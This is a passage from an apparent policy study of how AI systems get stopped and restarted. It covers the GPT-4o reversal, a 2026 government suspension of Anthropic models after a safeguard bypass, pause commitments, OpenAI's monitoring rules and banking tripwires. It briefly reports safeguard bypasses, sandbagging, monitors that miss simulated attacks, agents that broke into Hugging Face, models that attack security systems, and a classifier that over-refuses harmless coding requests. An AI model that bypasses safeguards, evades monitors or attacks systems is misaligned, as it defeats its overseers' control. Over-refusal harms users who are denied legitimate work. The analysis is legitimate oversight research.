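OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. The company wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with one system that chose among them automatically. It did not claim that GPT-4o was unsafe, although in April it had withdrawn an update that made the model excessively flattering.

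Users protested on Reddit and X. Some had built working routines around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend and found its successor cold. The next day Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it came back unchanged. He later called the sudden removal a mistake.

Pressure succeeded here too, but it reversed a commercial decision. OpenAI had not cited a fault that needed fixing, and a company that believed its model was dangerous might have held out longer. The case is better evidence of how quickly scattered users can organise. They needed no lobbyists, because the company could read their complaints directly and many of them were paying monthly subscribers.

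OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision despite further protests. The company had given two weeks' notice, newer models let users adjust their tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Families had also sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had contributed to suicides, but OpenAI did not cite the lawsuits as a reason. Because so much had changed since August, it is hard to say which changes made the second removal possible.

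### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable went on general release on 9 June 2026 with strong restrictions on hacking-related requests, while Mythos, which has fewer, went to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a beneficiary helped to set off the shutdown, whether or not Jassy intended it.

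Accounts of the next day differ. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to the company described a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred access by any foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m.

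The government did not publish the order or its evidence. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also pointed to the bypass and to what they saw as Anthropic's failure to take it seriously. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos.

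No other department had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. Besides disputing that the bypass was serious, the company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases. (Whether the government had acted arbitrarily is a separate question from how the shutdown ended.)

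The company also pressed hard in private. Its technical staff were in Washington within two days and met officials almost daily. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Dario Amodei first telephoned officials to ask for a reversal, then took a hands-off role that helped to reduce friction, while another founder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick. Outside the company, nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter asking for the order to be lifted, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

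Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter, with export controls among the subjects (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). This is weak evidence about this dispute, because the order came only 18 days before the quarter ended and the total covers many other issues.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a restricted group of US organisations use Mythos again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious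 activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

These events fit the view that the two sides fixed a fault. Amazon demonstrated a bypass, Anthropic blocked it, government researchers tested the new safeguards, and access returned in stages. Officials had said during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed their concerns. Perez describes the restoration as a structured reopening that depended on evidence.

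They also fit a political settlement. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. If so, blocking the technique removed little danger. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable hacking abilities, although an official told Axios that no rival model reached Mythos's level. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Anthropic had its own reason to settle, because open hostility could have obstructed its stock market listing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) makes this point and calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

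The result of the test differs for each stated fault. Anthropic blocked the bypass before Fable returned. It is much less clear whether the risk of foreign military use was addressed, because Fable returned to users around the world and neither side has announced a way to check who they are. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had satisfied him.

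Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, the case for an emergency order looks weaker, and the repair is harder to assess. But this is the company's summary, and it may leave out reservations the researchers had. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the outcome was a repair, a settlement or both. Publishing the test results would help, as would knowing how the government treats another developer whose model has the same weakness.

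### What the cases have in common

| Case | Length of stop | Stated fault | Remedied before restart? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | About 4 weeks | Privacy breaches, inaccuracy, risk to children | Partly | Repair, with some promises outstanding |
| Altman's dismissal | Under 5 days | Lack of candour | No | Pressure won |
| GPT-4o, first removal | A few days | None | Nothing to remedy | Pressure won |
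| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days for Fable | Safeguard bypass, foreign military use | Bypass yes, foreign use unclear | Cannot be told apart |

The two quickest reversals involved no repair. Repairs take time, so a restart within days should arouse suspicion unless the fault was trivial. In both cases the authority was part of the organisation that stood to lose, and it depended on the people who were protesting. The Garante and the Commerce Department could function without OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff or customers, and both obtained changes before they gave way. However, four famous cases cannot establish a rule, and they leave out every system that an authority considered stopping but quietly left alone.

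### The wider record

Perez's incident study covers far more cases in much less detail. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, as of May 2026. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the coding rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. They first excluded 187 incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, leaving 1,213. For these, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed before that stage began.

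The system was stopped in only 241 incidents. Developers and other private organisations accounted for 76 of these stops, government orders for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Automatic technical cut-offs, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch, accounted for the other 32.

In the other 972 incidents, about 80% of the total, the system kept running or the harm ran its course. Perez divides them by what a stop would have needed:

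| Position when no stop occurred | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped the system but did not | 340 |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use | 506 |
| The technology to stop the system did not exist | 126 |

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor any other body halted it. By contrast, among agents for which a stop was possible but absent, authority was the missing element in only 14% of cases.

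The split between law and technology is the least secure part of these results. The two models' answers matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on feasibility. Perez also classed harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that the law lacked a duty to act and a cross-border remedy. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of screening such content would class many of them as technical. The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable, but the database records things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include cases where stopping a system prevented harm.

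The categories Perez describes do not record why nobody acted in the 340 incidents where someone could have. An official may have yielded to a developer's lobbying, never heard of the fault, doubted the evidence, or reasonably judged that a stop would do more harm. Beneficiary pressure could therefore explain all of these cases or almost none.

Lobbying may also explain some of the 506 incidents with no legal authority, if companies had earlier persuaded lawmakers not to create one. The database relies on news reports, which would seldom reveal either kind of lobbying. To measure it, a researcher would need the regulator's internal files and records of its meetings with the company, and would have to compare what officials recommended before those meetings with what they did afterwards.

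## Automatic triggers: shutdown rules set in advance

In some of the incidents Perez studied, nobody stopped the AI system even though it could have been stopped. An automatic trigger could prevent this by settling the decision before beneficiaries start to protest. But people still have to write the rule, take the measurement and carry out the shutdown, and beneficiaries can pressure all of them.

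### Five elements of a trigger

Suppose a regulator writes a rule for the prescription checker in the twelve hospitals. Every month, pharmacists test it on 2,000 prescriptions that each contain a dangerous drug combination. If it misses three or more, the hospitals must switch it off within a day. The health minister can suspend the rule for 30 days.

| Element | In this rule | How a beneficiary could weaken it |
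|---|---|---|
| Measured condition | Dangerous combinations missed in the test | Count only mistakes that injured a patient |
| Threshold | Three misses in 2,000 | Raise it to ten |
| Who measures | Hospital pharmacists | Let the developer run the test |
| Action | Switch-off within a day | Replace it with a written warning |
| Override | A 30-day suspension by the minister | Renew the suspension every month |

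A minister who suspends a shutdown has to defend the decision in public, and in the earlier model the trigger holds only if overriding it damages the authority enough. Changes to the measured condition attract much less attention. Years before anyone is hurt, a technical committee could decide to count only mistakes that injure a patient, and the rule would then trigger a shutdown only after the harm it should have prevented. The developer would probably be influential on such a committee because it knows the system best. It could also defeat the rule on its own by training the system on the 2,000 test prescriptions.

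Writing the rule early still helps, because fewer people have a reason to defend the model before the hospitals depend on it, and no developer yet knows whose product will fail.

Some companies have not specified the threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) noted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities but not the scores that would trigger particular responses. Anthropic had not yet defined the capabilities for its next safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing its model's score is making a new decision rather than following a rule set in advance.

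### Stop rules, lapsing permissions and technical cut-offs

The hospital rule is a stop rule, which means the system runs until a measurement triggers a shutdown. If the pharmacists are too busy to run the test, the model stays on, so missing evidence favours the beneficiaries.

A lapsing permission has the opposite default, stopping the system on a set date unless somebody renews it. A missed test or a deadlocked committee therefore also leads to a stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for a possible government project to build AI that matches humans at every mental task. At formal checkpoints, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, before starting the next stage.

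A permission that lapses unless renewed puts the burden on those who want to continue, but it doesn't make the authority more willing to resist pressure. An authority that refuses to order a stop because it counts the losses from removal twice would probably sign the renewal too. A lapsing permission helps most when beneficiaries would otherwise win by delaying the decision or withholding evidence, and less once renewal has become routine.

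Hardware could enforce such a permission. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* recounts a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would work only with a valid authorisation. An authority could then end a dangerous project by letting its chips' operating licence expire. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated tampering, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones included the mechanism. Late renewals by the licensing office would cut off harmless users, so beneficiaries would have a fair argument for long licences and generous grace periods, both of which would weaken the threat of shutdown.

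A time limit can also favour the developer. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using newly trained models in research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Under his proposal, the restriction would expire and the work would go ahead if the agency did nothing.

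A technical cut-off acts without a human decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that would check the reasoning and actions of the company's new Astra model and automatically stop work that might be unauthorised. OpenAI expects false alarms, even on work unrelated to security, and plans to adjust the system to reduce them. People can still lobby the engineers who set the classifiers' sensitivity, and each customer who complains about an interrupted task adds to the case for a looser setting.

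The override also varies by product. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may have to review the action before continuing. The override may therefore belong to the person who most wants the task finished. For businesses that connect their own software to the model, the task stops. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which Axios also describes, leaves the decision to a human operator and automates only carrying it out, by blocking the credentials that an AI agent needs.

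### When the threshold is hard to measure

Chance alone could set off the hospital rule. Suppose the regulator considers one miss in 1,000 acceptable. A model at that level will miss two prescriptions per test on average, but if its errors are independent, it will miss three or more in about 32% of tests. A model that is twice as bad will miss four on average, yet it will pass about 24% of the time. With 20,000 prescriptions and a threshold of 30 misses, the chance of failing the acceptable model falls to about 2%, and the chance of passing the worse one falls to about 4%. The developer would find the result much harder to dispute, but the pharmacists would have ten times as much work.

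Dangerous capabilities are harder to test than missed prescriptions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better techniques may later reveal more. It also plans for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. A trigger based on observed misbehaviour can fail because monitors miss things. Axios reports that Anthropic tried its internal monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

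Sometimes the definition of a trigger is itself in doubt. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also count a doubling in the speed of AI progress if automation was a plausible cause and further acceleration seemed likely. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

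In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of this to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That resembles the doubling in the policy, but METR used a different baseline and a narrower range of tasks. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the threshold was some way off, and the policy lets Anthropic itself decide whether that is true.

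### When the developer grades its own test

A developer knows its model better than anyone and has the most to lose from a bad result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

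OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and make the final decisions. They can also decide without the group. The board may reverse their decisions.

Outside reviewers could correct a biased result, and Anthropic has fairly strict rules for choosing them. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on AI developers for their income, and they may publish their disagreements. But the policy requires a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits important information from the public version of its risk report. Unless the Trust asks, then, no outsider has to check the company's judgement until the company itself has concluded that the threshold is crossed. Even then, the reviewer can criticise the decision but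 cannot stop the model.

Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate a project's risks from those who manage them, and would have Congress give an expert board binding authority over training. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants the outside evaluators he proposed in September to have the same access as employees. Under either arrangement, someone other than the developer would do the evaluation, but beneficiaries would also have a new group of people to lobby.

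### When the stop itself would do harm

Perez uses an escalator to show that even a simple stop button can fail in two ways. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. But if anyone can press the button, someone may also stop the escalator suddenly for no reason and injure the people on it. Engineers deal with this problem in process plants by shutting them down in sequence, because shutting everything off at once would be dangerous.

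A trigger that would cause serious harm by firing is also less credible. If everyone expects the minister to suspend the hospital rule rather than cancel hundreds of operations, the developer has little reason to fear it. A smaller action may work better. In the earlier model, a complete stop was wrong once dependence had raised the removal cost to $25 million, because the expected harm was only $20 million. Suppose restricting the AI to hospitals with enough pharmacists to check its work would cost $4 million and remove half of the danger. The restriction would avoid $10 million in expected harm, which is more than its cost even if the authority counts that cost twice, as $8 million.

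Graded actions also have a weakness, because a beneficiary can always argue for one more mild step before the severe one. The rule therefore needs to set in advance when a restriction becomes a full shutdown.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have written triggers into their safety frameworks. These are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says they laid a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels that each paired a degree of dangerous capability with the precautions it required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to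 pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the trigger before it removed the pause. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. A model's ability to copy and adapt itself, which had required stronger safeguards, now only prompted more testing. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the one below.

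Anthropic gave a technical reason for each of these changes. For example, fixed tests might miss new dangers, and frequent assessments had left staff too little time to improve the assessments themselves. The new argument also required the company to show that a model was safe. But the changes left more to the company's judgement at the time of the decision, when pressure would be greatest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

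Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member rejected the idea of "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

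The argument has some force, because the earlier model assumed that a pause would remove the danger completely. If rivals' AI systems posed much of the same danger, a pause might cut the chance of serious harm only from 10% to 7%. It would then cost $12 million and avoid only $6 million in expected harm, so even an authority under no pressure would decide against it.

This calculation leaves out how rivals respond. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argued that weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company more reason to weaken its commitments further. A clause in OpenAI's framework could contribute to this cycle. It allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the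 rival.

Other critics doubted that the original commitment had been worth much. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always paid too little attention to the harm its current products could do, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety and other signatories of a joint statement accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) described a gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct. The criticism does not refute the argument about rivals, but it raises the question of why a company that considers the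 race dangerous should be trusted to decide when to leave it.

The July 2026 policy contains two conditional commitments to delay. Both apply to models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
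- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In a close race with even one careless rival, neither commitment requires a delay. That may well be the usual case, since Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but this leaves the decision to its discretion. The procedure for changing the policy is also simple. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes it. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

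The company did stop some work later that year. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer stop.

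This pause was voluntary, and the company chose when to make it. Amodei now wants a law that would block training or deployment when a model reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. The law would also bind rivals, which would address Anthropic's main objection to its own former promise. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for restraining the officials who would control the kill switch. Le Pogam also warns that leading companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules, Freedom Bunker reports.

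### OpenAI's promise to halt at "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI changed this rule in April 2025. A model now counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. It also promised to keep the risk of severe harm sufficiently low during development. OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing the standards, but further development would then have to meet them.

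OpenAI had not written those standards in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The framework gave examples of safeguards only for High, the level below. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described even that standard as "super vague".

OpenAI's framework was tested on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August, many tasks were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement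 learning on its latest models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said that it would revise the framework.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI did not halt all development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, but OpenAI had promised to halt. The company could argue that the promise applied to a model that had reached the Critical level, and that until September it had said only that Astra might have done so. It could also argue that the stricter controls of early August were the standards it had promised to specify, so any work meeting them could go ahead.

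Neither defence is easy to check. OpenAI announced new controls but did not publish a general standard for Critical models, and on 18 August it had only started to implement some of the stronger security requirements. It also chose when to make the formal finding. Because it declared Astra Critical and adequately protected on the same day, it never publicly considered the model Critical but unsafe to develop, which was the one situation in which its promise would clearly have required a halt.

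OpenAI therefore kept part of its promise. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research and strengthened its safeguards before release. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not carry out the full halt that an outsider would have expected from the promise's wording. Whether it had to depends on when Astra crossed the threshold and what standards existed by then. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman explained the slowdown by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. That promise is much easier to keep than a promise to halt, because lesser measures can satisfy it.

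### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI adopted a narrower rule for suspicious activity during training and testing. Classifiers monitor a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern.

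If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, as well as every other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for that work.

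Like a permission that lapses unless renewed, the rule leads to a pause when there is doubt. It is also fairly easy to obey. Stopping one training run may set a team back by days, but it does not cut off customers or threaten the company's revenue, so beneficiaries have less reason to fight the rule. These features probably make it more credible than a promise to halt a whole model.

The rule still depends on OpenAI's own staff, including researchers who want their run to finish, to agree on what counts as conclusive. OpenAI's account of the rule does not cover who may restart a paused activity or on what evidence. The company says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but it is easier to build a monitor for an attack engineers already understand than for a new one.

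The two half-hours could also add up to an hour between detection and a pause, which is a long time for software that can attack many targets at once. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the delay but also the responders' chance to catch a false alarm before the work stops.

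## How automatic triggers have worked in banking, budgets, fisheries and app regulation

AI companies have rarely had to act on the triggers they wrote. Lawmakers and regulators in other fields have used similar rules for decades, often under strong pressure to set them aside.

### Closing banks before their capital runs out

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US regulators often practised forbearance, leaving insolvent banks and savings institutions open in the hope that they would recover. The owners of an insolvent bank have little left to lose and can keep gambling with government-insured deposits. In 1991 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases. GAO's *Bank Supervision* proposed a "tripwire system" that would require strong action in response to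 specific unsafe practices.

Congress passed a narrower rule that year, known as prompt corrective action. Its thresholds are based on capital, roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the fund that insures them. *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), sets out five capital categories. The table includes only two of the ratios. The first weights a bank's assets by their risk, and the second does not.

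| Category | Risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No payout that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a recovery plan within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Further orders, such as to sell shares, shrink or replace managers |
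| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | – | Closure, generally within 90 days |

The regulator can depart from the 90-day rule only if it documents why another course would work better and the FDIC agrees, so the two agencies share the blame for any forbearance. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one, again with the FDIC's agreement. If the bank's capital is still critically low, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell to that level, the regulator must close the bank. The only exception is a bank that has a positive net worth, is keeping to its recovery plan, has sound earnings and is reducing its bad loans. Even then, the heads of both agencies must certify that they do not expect it to fail.

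A bank's owners lose their investment when it closes, so they want more time. Federal regulators told GAO that the rule helped state regulators close banks "often in the face of significant pressure to forbear".

The first severe test came with the financial crisis of 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell below the thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without first falling below a threshold. The median loss was 27.7% of assets at failed banks that had fallen below a threshold and 29.1% at those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at the banks that had fallen below a threshold, a difference that could be due to chance.

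This comparison does not show what the losses would have been without the rule, because every bank in both groups was subject to it. The 25 exceptions also tended to be larger and may have relied more on unstable funding. The comparison would also leave out two benefits that FDIC officials described: many banks held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and the 90 days' notice gave buyers time to study a failing bank and bid more for it.

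*Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Prescott and Walter, 2015) compares small and mid-sized banks in the crises before and after the reforms. In the quarter before failure, the average failing bank had capital of about −1.5% of assets in 1986–92 and +1.5% in 2007–13, so supervisors had evidently obeyed the closure rule. Yet the FDIC's losses rose from about 14% of failed banks' assets to about 24%, and neither the banks' balance sheets nor local economic conditions explained the increase. The closure rule and higher capital requirements together did seem to reduce the number of failures.

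### Why capital falls late

The rule failed to cut losses because a bank's reported capital can be much higher than its real capital. Balla and colleagues found that, in a crisis, a failed bank's assets were typically worth only 75% to 85% of their stated value. Suppose a bank reports assets of $100 million and debts of $98.5 million, leaving capital of 1.5%. If the assets sell for $80 million, its creditors and the insurance fund lose $18.5 million, even though the regulator closed the bank while it still appeared solvent.

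Loans usually go bad before the accounts record a loss on them, and managers have some freedom over when to record it. At the end of 2007, non-performing loans came to 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1.0% at comparable healthy banks, according to GAO. Regulators had put 82.5% of the 252 failed banks GAO examined on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically about 21 months ahead. But regulators acted on these warnings inconsistently, and could still wait, as they had in the past, until the trigger forced them to act.

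In *When time is not on our side*, Cole and White (2017) estimated that delays in closing 433 banks cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of the FDIC's total cost. According to Florida Atlantic University, the banks had crossed the paper's alternative thresholds 12 to 18 months before they closed. The estimate depends on those thresholds and covers only banks that closed. A stricter rule would probably also have closed some banks that would have recovered.

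The best evidence on who should measure capital comes from a natural experiment. Some banks alternate between federal examiners and state examiners, who tend to be more lenient, so chance partly determined which banks had the stricter supervisor as the crisis began. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that stricter supervision made banks recognise more of their losses. It raised the chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4%, and failing banks closed about a year sooner. Their failures cost the insurance fund about 9% less relative to assets. But stricter supervision also reduced lending during the crisis, including types of loan with relatively low default rates. The same written threshold can therefore be strict or lenient depending on who checks the accounts.

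### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its capital ratios had shown no sign of trouble. Its parent company's main capital ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of similar size. But rising interest rates had reduced the market value of its bonds, and by the third quarter of 2022 the unrealised losses came to 110% of the bank's capital, according to a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for another $100 billion by the time regulators closed the bank the next day.

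According to GAO, the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which closed the same weekend, cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion. Supervisors had criticised Silicon Valley Bank's management of its cash since 2018 but never completed an enforcement action. Kupiec (2023) argued in Senate testimony that they already had ample powers to intervene. The FDIC manual partly supports this argument, because a regulator can move a bank down a category for unsafe practices even if its capital is adequate. However, the regulator cannot use this power to place a bank in the lowest category, which requires closure.

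A trigger based on market values would have fired earlier, but perhaps at too many banks at once. Credit Slips' *The Financial Regulatory Credibility Problem* (2023) argued that many banks would have fallen below the thresholds if they had valued their securities at market prices, and that regulators would help them delay recognising the losses. A more accurate measure could therefore make regulators more likely to override the trigger.

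In 2011, GAO asked regulators to consider triggers based on warning signs other than capital, but they decided not to recommend any to Congress. FDIC officials noted that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) put the proposal to Congress directly, but Congress had not acted on it by February 2026.

### Deficit targets that moved

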